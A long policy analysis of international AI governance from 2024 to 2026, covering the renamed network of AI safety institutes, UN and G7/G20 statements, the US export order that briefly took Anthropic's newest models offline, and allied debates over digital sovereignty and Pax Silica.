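The US government launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election. This carried out a plan that governments had made in Seoul that May. The members were the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Singapore, Kenya and the EU. The network was meant to help the institutes test models in comparable ways, so that one government could rely on another's results. It could not approve or ban a model.

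For the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had made free to download, on its academic knowledge, tendency to invent answers and ability in several languages. Small differences in how testers word a question or set up a model can change its score, so the institutes needed to find out how closely their results would agree. In 2025 members compared models' safeguards in different languages and tried tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

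On 3 June 2025 Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and given it a new purpose. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The center would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Its list of tasks also included assessing the AI systems of America's adversaries, but did not mention loss of human control.

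Lutnick also told the center to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The office that had brought the allies' institutes together was now supposed to oppose some of the allies' laws. It continued to test models, though. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the center announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

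The network dropped "safety" from its name six months after the American institute did. Its members met in San Diego in early December 2025 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's "long-term priorities" and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, had reported the change a day earlier, based on a draft document.

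American influence on the new name is likely, though nobody has confirmed it and none of these accounts identifies the member that proposed it. The United States is an obvious candidate, because it hosted the meeting and had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name. That institute, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which mainly works on measurement. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the aim of American participation as practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". But Britain had also renamed its institute, and may have suggested the change to keep the Americans involved.

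The network's technical work changed much less than its name. In early 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, which the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises. They agreed, for example, that testers should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, state how uncertain their results are, and consider different languages and cultures. These points followed from the earlier exercises. The members met again in Seoul, and in July they published a longer guide to automated tests of language models (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026).

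They left open whether tests should use "risk models", which explain how what a test measures could lead to real harm. A high score on a virology exam, for instance, does not by itself show that a model would help someone make a weapon. Some participants pointed out that many tests, such as public benchmarks, are not meant to measure risk. This is an ordinary scientific disagreement, and there is no sign that Washington caused it. But if the network settled on measuring abilities without considering what harm they could do, its results would be less useful to a government deciding whether a model is safe.

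### The United Nations

The United States had earlier led the UN's work on AI. Biden's administration introduced the first major General Assembly resolution on AI, which all 193 members supported (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). In August 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution creating a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments would exchange views. Members endorsed that resolution unanimously, according to Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*, so the Trump administration did not block it.

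The United States took a much harder position a month later, at a Security Council debate on AI that South Korea, a US ally, convened on 24 September. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", Axios (2025) reported. He also called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Instead of common rules, he offered to help other countries build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure.

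The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* describes the dialogue's opening meeting at the General Assembly the next day, where delegates discussed AI's social, economic and scientific effects. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. American allies in Europe and Asia openly opposed Washington by voting in favour, although they risked little by supporting a panel of scientists.

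The dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States took part only at working level. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and using AI in ways that preserve liberty. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, argued that governments needed a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

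The scientific panel presented its first report at the same meeting. Bengio chaired the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and they made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. So far, the panel's work has not resembled the "centralized control" that Kratsios described. The Americans could still object that governments might later use its findings to justify international rules.

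### The safety report and the New Delhi summit

The UN panel overlaps with an older project that Bengio also leads, the International AI Safety Report, which the governments at Bletchley commissioned. The United States backed the first edition in January 2025 but declined to back the second, published in February 2026. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier versions but would not endorse the final one. They gave no public reason, so it is unclear whether they disliked the findings or were simply avoiding international texts.

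All the other allies took part in the report. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The countries included Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Germany and four other EU members. Nominating an adviser did not commit a government to every conclusion, since the experts had full control of the content. They found that the evidence for several risks had grown and that techniques for managing those risks were improving but still insufficient. The American absence did not prevent or weaken the report, but the United States no longer backed the shared account of the risks.

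The report was ready for the next summit in the Bletchley series, which India held in New Delhi later that month. On 20 February Kratsios, who led the American delegation, again said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to the Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that AI could not lead to a brighter future if it was "subject to bureaucracies and centralized control", according to a fuller version of his remarks published by Common Dreams.

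The United States nevertheless signed the summit's declaration the following day. China and Britain were also among the 86 signatories, though Britain, like the United States, had refused to sign in Paris. The declaration called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and promoted sharing its benefits, but the measures it listed were voluntary. Campaigners complained that the text was too general to protect anyone. The signatories made no commitment to test frontier models before release and did not return to the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had promised in Seoul.

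Despite Kratsios's speech, the administration could sign the declaration without accepting what it called global governance, because the declaration set up no body with power over AI companies. The allies got the American signature they had missed in Paris, but only on a text that required very little of its signatories.

### The G7 statements of 2025 and 2026

The G7 consists of the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy, and the EU attends its meetings. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process and wrote a voluntary code of conduct for developers. The code covered testing models for biological threats and the ability to copy themselves. Kraus reported that a former Biden adviser said the G7 had based the code largely on promises companies had made to the White House.

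The G7 leaders chose a very different emphasis at their June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. Kraus points out that the word "safety" does not appear in their statement on AI (G7, 2025). The leaders concentrated on helping governments and small businesses adopt the technology. Their main worries were its demand for electricity and the risk that poorer countries would be left out. They called for "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI" and mentioned national security, but said nothing about biological weapons or testing the most capable models.

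Kraus considers the Trump administration's influence the main reason for this change. He argues that leaders who wanted to calm relations with Trump may have hesitated to press for policies he disliked. He also cites competition with China, corporate lobbying and the growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable. France had begun to oppose rules for general-purpose models in 2023, partly to protect Mistral. Canada, the host, had already decided to emphasize AI regulation less. The leaders might therefore have agreed on a similar text without American pressure, though probably not one that left out safety completely.

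The G7 leaders returned to the risks of AI a year later in Évian, France. Their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) contains a paragraph on "the rapid advancement of capabilities of frontier artificial intelligence models". In it they asked finance ministers and central banks to discuss the opportunities and risks with supervisors and technology companies, and asked the G7's cybersecurity experts to share more information and identify good practices. Trump agreed to this text, as he did to the one in Kananaskis.

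The new paragraph was specific about cybersecurity and finance but much narrower than the Hiroshima code. Digital ministers had gone further in May. They expressed concern about biological threats as well as cyberattacks and misuse, according to CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection*. They also approved a revised system for companies to report how they manage risks under the Hiroshima process. Tanner and colleagues note that none of the leaders' texts mentioned that process.

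| | Kananaskis, June 2025 | Évian, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject of the AI passage | Adoption by governments and small businesses | Frontier models, cybersecurity and the financial system |
| Main concerns | Electricity demand and unequal access | Risks from more capable models, including to finance |
| Action on frontier AI | None | Talks among finance officials; information-sharing on cybersecurity |

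The difference is most likely due to progress in AI, since that is the reason the leaders gave. Trump was also easier to deal with than at some earlier summits. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) suggests that poor poll ratings, the coming midterm elections and the Supreme Court's limits on his tariffs may have contributed.

Macron described a more ambitious agreement than the written statement contains. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), he said the leaders had agreed to work on a "platform for discussion and cooperation" among democracies, which would set common standards and share information on security. Ministers were to finalise it in September. Macron was the host and wanted the summit to look successful, so his account is weaker evidence of American consent than a text Trump had approved.

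### The American presidency of the G20

In November 2025 the United States stayed away from the G20 summit in Johannesburg and declined to join a leaders' declaration that dealt with AI as a tool for development, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. On 1 December it took over the G20 presidency, which gave it a chance to propose the group's agenda. All the allies covered here belong to the G20, individually or through the EU, as do China, Russia and India. One of the presidency's three themes was prosperity through "limiting regulatory burdens", according to the US Department of State's *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (2025).

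Lutnick and Kratsios hosted the G20's technology ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in early September 2026. Before the meeting, a White House official said the United States would ask members not to create new institutions to govern AI, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026). Canada indicated that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. The heads of OpenAI and Nvidia attended, and Musk spoke by video.

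All the members accepted the American approach, at least in general terms. In *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), G20 ministers promised to encourage investment, make it easier to bring new technologies to market and apply existing sector-specific rules. The principles also ask governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI and to consider the drawbacks of delaying useful products, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). A second G20 text (2026) covers AI training and jobs.

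This was the administration's clearest diplomatic success on AI. Allies that had signed the Paris declaration without the United States now signed an American text that discouraged new regulators. But the principles are not binding, and MeriTalk quotes them as asking governments to rely on existing sector rules only "where appropriate". The EU could sign without changing the AI Act or closing its AI Office, because it can argue that sector rules are not enough for general-purpose models. Virkkunen, who represented the European Commission, still raised the dangers of unpredictable AI models and said that agreement among so many countries was "not easy", according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026).

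The principles also did not stop Britain, an ally that accepted them in September, from seeking new powers over frontier AI in October. They may matter more in countries that have not yet decided whether to regulate, because a minister who opposes a new law can now cite an agreement among the world's largest economies.

The ministers left formal adoption to the leaders' summit in Florida in December. On 4 December negotiators were still divided over some sections of the leaders' declaration, according to a Russian ambassador cited by the state news agency RIA Novosti in *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026).

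### The arguments over global bodies

American officials had two main objections to global bodies for AI. The first was that they would slow innovation, as Vance had said in Paris about AI regulation in general. An international regulator would also need many governments' consent to correct a mistake. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the ministers in Chapel Hill that governments should regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave hypothetical harm alone, TechRepublic reported. That approach is sensible for many uses of AI. If hiring software turns out to be unfair, a government can tighten the rules and compensate the people affected.

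The argument is weaker for the dangers that the allies discussed at Bletchley. If governments wait for an AI-assisted epidemic before deciding whether to test models for biological risks, they will be too late to prevent it. The UN's scientific panel argued similarly in its first report that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act. This supports preparing early, but it does not show that a global body would do the job better than national institutes.

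The second objection was about China. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation and that Chinese companies had tried to shape those bodies' standards on facial recognition and surveillance. China does want a larger role, and in July 2026 it gathered 29 countries to sign an agreement establishing a World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. No Western country joined, and experts at a meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the organization was more symbolic than a source of clear commitments.

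China's ambitions led the allies to a different conclusion, that Chinese influence at the UN is likely to grow if China sends ministers while the United States sends junior officials. The same experts agreed that American involvement would improve any international body's chances of making progress. Washington preferred to build its own groups. In June 2026 it persuaded 34 other countries to sign a statement supporting a "pro-growth" approach to AI at a summit of Pax Silica, its partnership on AI and computer chip supply chains. The EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined the partnership at that summit, so several governments that wanted more international oversight were also willing to work within an American-led group.

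In Évian, Macron tried to answer the objection about China. He said that democracies had to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes and people who threatened their security, but that "the answer cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies". A group of democracies could set common testing standards without giving China a vote, but it would have little control over Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models.

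## Access to American AI as leverage from June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days before the G7 summit in Évian, the US Department of Commerce barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models because of a suspected security flaw. Anthropic shut both down worldwide that evening. No account describes the department asking an ally to change a law in return for access, but allied governments now knew that Washington could cut them off from frontier AI within hours. The EU still joined Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains, later that month, but no EU country signed the partnership's next declaration in November.

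### The order and the worldwide shutdown

Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April and gave it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Members of this scheme, Project Glasswing, were supposed to use Mythos to repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access by early June.

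On 9 June the company released two products built on one new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to stop people using it for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to approved Glasswing members. The US government and Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

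Export controls usually stop companies from sending sensitive goods or technology abroad. They can also apply within the United States, where giving controlled technology to a foreigner counts as a "deemed export". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's client note, calls the order the first known use of export controls against a specific frontier model. Someone who uses a model through a website receives its answers but not the model itself, and Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports doubts about whether laws on transferring technology could cover this kind of use.

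The government did not explain the security concern in detail in its letter, but later accounts agree on the main facts. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about this. Officials feared that hostile users could reach the model's full cyber abilities in the same way. They spent about a day in tense calls with Anthropic, and a senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

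Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. The company said the technique was narrow, led only to routine defensive work, and exposed flaws that weaker models from several developers could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but many independent specialists agreed with it. In an open letter, cybersecurity executives and experts said the order had taken the best tools away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". The government had some reason for caution, since Anthropic had been warning since April that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), said that if a company describes its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

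Some observers suspected a different motive for the order. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or reflected extreme concern about national security.

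Neither motive concerns the AI Act or any other allied law. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* mentions reports that officials had wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models entirely while they assessed the risk, and had not set out to target Britain or Europe. That would explain why the order applied only to foreigners. Export law lets the Commerce Department restrict foreigners' access to a technology but not its sale to Americans, so a ban on foreigners may have been the quickest way to get the models taken offline.

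### How access returned

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington and negotiated with the government for over two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June he lifted all the controls. His letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model or to let foreigners in the United States use it.

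| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | Approved Glasswing members |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Selected American organisations |
| From 1 July | The public | Selected American organisations, with talks under way on adding others, including foreign ones |

American organisations therefore regained access to Mythos, the stronger model, before any ally did. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported at the start of July that Australia had regained access to Fable but not Mythos. Lifting the controls had removed the legal barrier, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over which foreign partners could use Mythos.

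Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company did to satisfy Washington. Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also made Fable refuse more harmless requests. The company promised to give the US government earlier access to powerful new models, share information about new ways around its safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It made these promises only to the US government, so the episode gave Washington more insight into Anthropic's future models but gave the allies nothing comparable.

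At the same time, the administration asked another developer, OpenAI, to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to partners that the US government had approved. Both companies complied but disliked making such arrangements case by case. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that they wanted the government to write down a process for reviewing new models.

### What the order did to the American argument

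In Paris, Vance had warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Sixteen months later the administration forced the withdrawal of a product that, by Anthropic's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people. No allied AI law had taken a frontier model off the market worldwide. A member of the House of Lords said the White House had gone from "no AI regulation at all to 100% control". This exaggerates the change, because American officials already tested models by agreement, and an executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review of new ones. But Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) also argues that the government was now regulating powerful AI in a way it had said it would not.

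The order applied to allies as well as adversaries, treating a British hospital and a Chinese intelligence agency alike. This makes it less convincing for the administration to claim that it had been consistent, though it could argue that Vance had also promised to keep advanced AI away from adversaries, and that acting against one specific danger is different from imposing paperwork on a whole industry. None of the accounts describes any consultation with allied governments beforehand. The EU had a particular reason to feel badly treated, because Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the order took that access away within days.

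American officials had also presented foreign rules as the main source of uncertainty for AI companies. A developer covered by the AI Act knows the rules in advance and can challenge a fine in court. Anthropic, by contrast, had to comply at once with a letter that arrived late on a Friday and did not explain the government's evidence. The company said it wanted governments to be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the American decision hasty and said the United States needed clearer and stronger rules, like those the EU was about to start enforcing.

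Advocates of binding rules could now argue that the alternative was improvised government control, which businesses might like even less. They could not show, however, that European law would have handled this flaw better. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risk of cyberattacks, but it sets no standard for how narrow a failure must be for a model to stay on the market, and the Commission could not yet fine these developers.

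The order also interfered with safety work. AISI had tested both models before release, but most of its staff were foreigners under American law. Chatham House said that restricting foreign access affected safety institutes outside the United States and weakened the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis. No export ban was in force by September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did not submit the model to AISI before the launch, although American organisations had received it for testing, according to a Financial Times report summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

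### Carney, the Commission and Macron

The first reactions from allied leaders were restrained. Carney, speaking in Ireland on 14 June, said that "nobody has done anything wrong" but that Canada and others would be at fault if they did not learn from the shutdown and diversify. He compared this to Canada's effort to rely less on the American market for trade, saying, "It is never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). The coming review of the North American trade agreement gave him a reason to avoid blaming Trump.

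The European Commission accepted that the new models created serious cybersecurity risks and objected mainly to how the US government had treated its partners. *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes the Commission's spokesman Regnier as saying that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The Commission also thought that existing EU laws on AI and cybersecurity could help Europe manage such risks on its own terms. The order thus gave the EU a new argument for keeping rules that the US government had asked it to weaken.

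Other European politicians were less diplomatic. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, called the order a "kill switch" and said it proved that concern about technological sovereignty "was never abstract" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight".

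Macron had made AI a priority of the French G7 presidency, and the order overshadowed the leaders' discussion of AI on 17 June. He called it a "good thing" that American officials had recognised the dangers of frontier models, but described their response as "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He argued that foreign customers would not buy models that Washington could switch off overnight, so the order would reduce the value of the American companies it was supposed to protect. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

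The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected foreign countries or companies use restricted American models, mainly to strengthen their cyber defences. Macron expected progress within weeks, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Von der Leyen told the same meeting that it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models, and praised American efforts to make developers act responsibly. She asked for access rather than an end to the controls. Such a scheme would have helped the G7 countries but left Washington to decide who counted as trusted. It might also have discouraged partners from passing laws that the Americans disliked, although there are no reports that anyone proposed such a condition.

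None of this clearly changed American policy. Access returned two weeks after the summit, but the public explanation was Anthropic's new safeguard, and American cybersecurity companies and investors had also complained. The allies also showed little interest in doing without the United States. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, used the summit to call for an American-led coalition on AI, and Canada supported the idea, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

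### Britain's failed request for an exemption

Starmer's government spent several days lobbying the administration to exempt Britain. A source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to City AM. American officials said they were more likely to lift the order for everyone than for particular allies, and DW reported that they had rejected the British request. Britain had refused to sign the Paris declaration, postponed its AI bill and renamed its safety institute, moves that critics had seen as attempts to please Washington. These decisions did not earn it better treatment than France over access to AI.

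Ministers presented the shutdown as a reason to build up British technology. Narayan, the AI minister, said that "the most advanced AI in the world was cut off for everyone in Britain". Al Carns, a Labour MP and former armed forces minister, complained that hospitals and companies testing the model had lost access to it because of a foreign government's decision.

The House of Lords debated the order on 16 June. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* identifies the two main speakers as Beeban Kidron, an independent member who campaigns on technology, and Baroness Lloyd of Effra, who answered for the government. According to Westminster Brief's record of the debate, Kidron asked whether AISI would draw up limits for AI systems used in Britain and whether ministers would include them in the promised AI bill, and another member said that AISI had found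 ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's models before launch and that the company had released the models anyway. The member concluded that voluntary cooperation was not enough and that AISI needed a legal power to delay or prevent the release of dangerous models.

Lloyd did not offer a bill. She said developers respected AISI and gave it early access, and that existing regulators were best placed to deal with AI in their own industries. Her government had held this position for months, so the shutdown did not immediately revive Britain's plans for binding rules. One member defended the Americans, saying they had no hidden agenda and had used the legislation available to them, and pointed out that American companies had also lost access.

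On 7 July Onwurah's House of Commons committee warned that British scientists could lose access to AI, quantum and space technology "at a whim" and asked for an overall plan, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* explains that the committee wanted ministers to decide where Britain needed to own a technology, where it could share one with partners and where access alone was enough.

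### The dispute over digital sovereignty

Digital sovereignty means a government's ability to run and regulate its digital systems without depending on another state. The idea was popular in Europe well before June 2026. The European Parliament had replaced Google with the French search engine Qwant, and Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved some public services away from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Early in June, the Commission proposed a package of laws to strengthen European cloud computing, chips and AI. Von der Leyen said that Europe must not depend on others for the technology that kept hospitals and energy grids running. The order came days later and added to existing support for this policy.

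Supporters of sovereignty want quite different things. The most ambitious want Europe or Britain to have its own frontier models, which would be slow and expensive. Clemens Fuest, president of the German economic research institute ifo, estimated that Europe had less than 5 percent of the world's AI infrastructure, against 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. Mistral, the leading European developer, was behind its American rivals. In the Lords debate, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, argued that the institute could lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". Such a model could be useful to public services but would be very unlikely to match Mythos.

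The British government had a more modest aim. Lloyd defined sovereignty as "leverage over key parts of the value chain", meaning that Britain would make something other countries could not do without. Her government planned to spend £1.1 billion on AI hardware and invest £500 million directly in British AI companies. Sharinee Jagtiani of the German Marshall Fund recommended "managed interdependence", in which countries buy from several suppliers and work more closely with other middle powers such as Canada, Japan and South Korea. Neither approach would have kept Fable running in June, but a hospital with a second supplier could have switched to another model.

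Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, made the American case for staying within a common system. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, he said the United States had to produce the best AI, make American-led systems "the global default" and secure the supply chains both depended on. He said opponents were already using these supply chains for political coercion and that "dependency is being used as a leash". He was evidently referring to China, which processes most of the world's rare earth minerals and has restricted their export.

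Helberg's reasoning counts against European digital sovereignty because no single ally can replace China as a supplier. If each ally pays for its own chips, clouds and models, they will duplicate one another's work and may all remain dependent on Chinese minerals. Pooling their strengths would be cheaper and would give each of them a secure supply sooner. This is a serious argument about minerals and chip factories, where not even the United States is self-sufficient, but it is much weaker for AI models. A European government that accepts American-led systems as its default is still dependent, and Helberg's image of a leash fits Europe's position in June rather well.

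### Pax Silica and the EU's decision to join

Helberg led the creation of Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. It was meant to connect friendly countries that control different parts of the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and to coordinate their export controls against China. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia joined before the EU.

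The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* is non-binding and consists mostly of shared aims. Its signatories recognise that reliable supply chains are "indispensable" to their economic security and that AI systems need to be trustworthy, but they do not promise to loosen any AI law. The version reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* has a paragraph recalling Trump's call for economic alliances that promote "trusted technology" and strengthen the prosperity of America and its partners. The copy on the Lithuanian government's website lacks this paragraph. The reason is not public, but European governments would have found the shorter text easier to sign.

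France objected most strongly to joining. French officials called the partnership an attempt to colonise Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact*, and said it contradicted the sovereignty policy the Commission had announced two weeks earlier. They worried less about chips than about who would set the terms for the technology Europe used. If members were expected to align their technical and security rules with American ones, the EU might find it harder to write its own. Paris denied reports that it alone was holding up the Commission's mandate to negotiate.

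Other governments were keener to join. Finland and Sweden had already signed individually, Germany and the Netherlands joined at the same June summit as the EU, and Italy was reportedly considering membership. The Commission argued that if member states were going to join anyway, they should do so as a bloc because this would create more opportunities for European companies. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, supports part of this reasoning, arguing that American strategy treats a divided Europe as easier to manage and that the lack of a common chip policy reduces Europe's bargaining power.

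The Commerce Department issued its order while Brussels was preparing to join the partnership, which embarrassed the Europeans who had argued for closer ties. The EU went ahead anyway. It could not make enough advanced chips, and staying out would not have restored access to Mythos. Its decision suggests that the shutdown had changed European opinion of American technology but had not yet reduced Europe's need for it.

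### The San Francisco Declaration

In November the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a broader agreement on economic security. EU countries resisted. According to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026), they complained of vague definitions, disagreed with the American terminology on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and saw risks to their regulatory autonomy. France had raised the objection about autonomy earlier, and it now had wider support.

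Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity in the middle of the month. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Neither Canada nor any EU member signed.

The signatories agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a "shared endeavour", according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). They wanted to do more against the unauthorised transfer and misuse of sensitive technology. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) adds that they planned five working groups and imposed no immediate trade restrictions. The Europeans apparently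 did not win the argument about terminology, since Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) calls the text an agreement to secure "super intelligence" supply chains.

None of these reports mentions a promise to change AI safety rules, so Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia gave up no safety mandate by signing. The EU had more to protect because Washington regarded much of the EU's digital law as a trade barrier, and the Turnberry statement was already vague about which rules the EU had promised to address. Refusing another vague text was a sensible precaution, even if nobody intended to use the text against the AI Act.

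In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" in the name of security.

### Whether the allies have leverage too

Supporters of integration think it gives the allies leverage over Washington. American developers need chips that companies in Taiwan make with machines from the Dutch company ASML, along with Japanese materials and South Korean memory, so the American government would endanger its own AI industry by treating these countries badly. Allies that join Pax Silica can also influence its rules on exports and investment before Washington adopts them. Macron's warning about lost sales also assumes mutual dependence, since American companies expect to earn much of their revenue abroad.

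Critics reply that the dependence is one-sided because Washington built the partnership, chairs it and controls the most valuable product. The events of June support them. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia were members of Pax Silica on the day of the order, but they lost access along with everyone else. They received no warning or exemption and, as far as anyone has reported, did not regain access to Mythos any sooner.

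Speed also favours the United States. Anthropic could disable a model within hours, whereas the loss of Dutch machines would take months to affect an American chip designer. An ally that cut off such exports would damage its own companies and invite retaliation, so the threat is credible only in an extreme dispute, not over a model that might return in three weeks. The allies' position in the supply chain probably protects them against a long, deliberate American embargo, but it did not protect them from a sudden order that Washington had not aimed at them.

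As far as is publicly known, the administration has not used access to AI models to demand weaker regulation. It came closest in August 2025, when Trump threatened to limit chip exports to countries with digital taxes, but he did not carry out the threat against the EU. US officials no longer need to state such a threat, because a minister considering a strict law on frontier models now has to consider whether Washington might respond by restricting access to them. The minister also has to consider whether a country that can lose access overnight should leave decisions about safety to the Americans.

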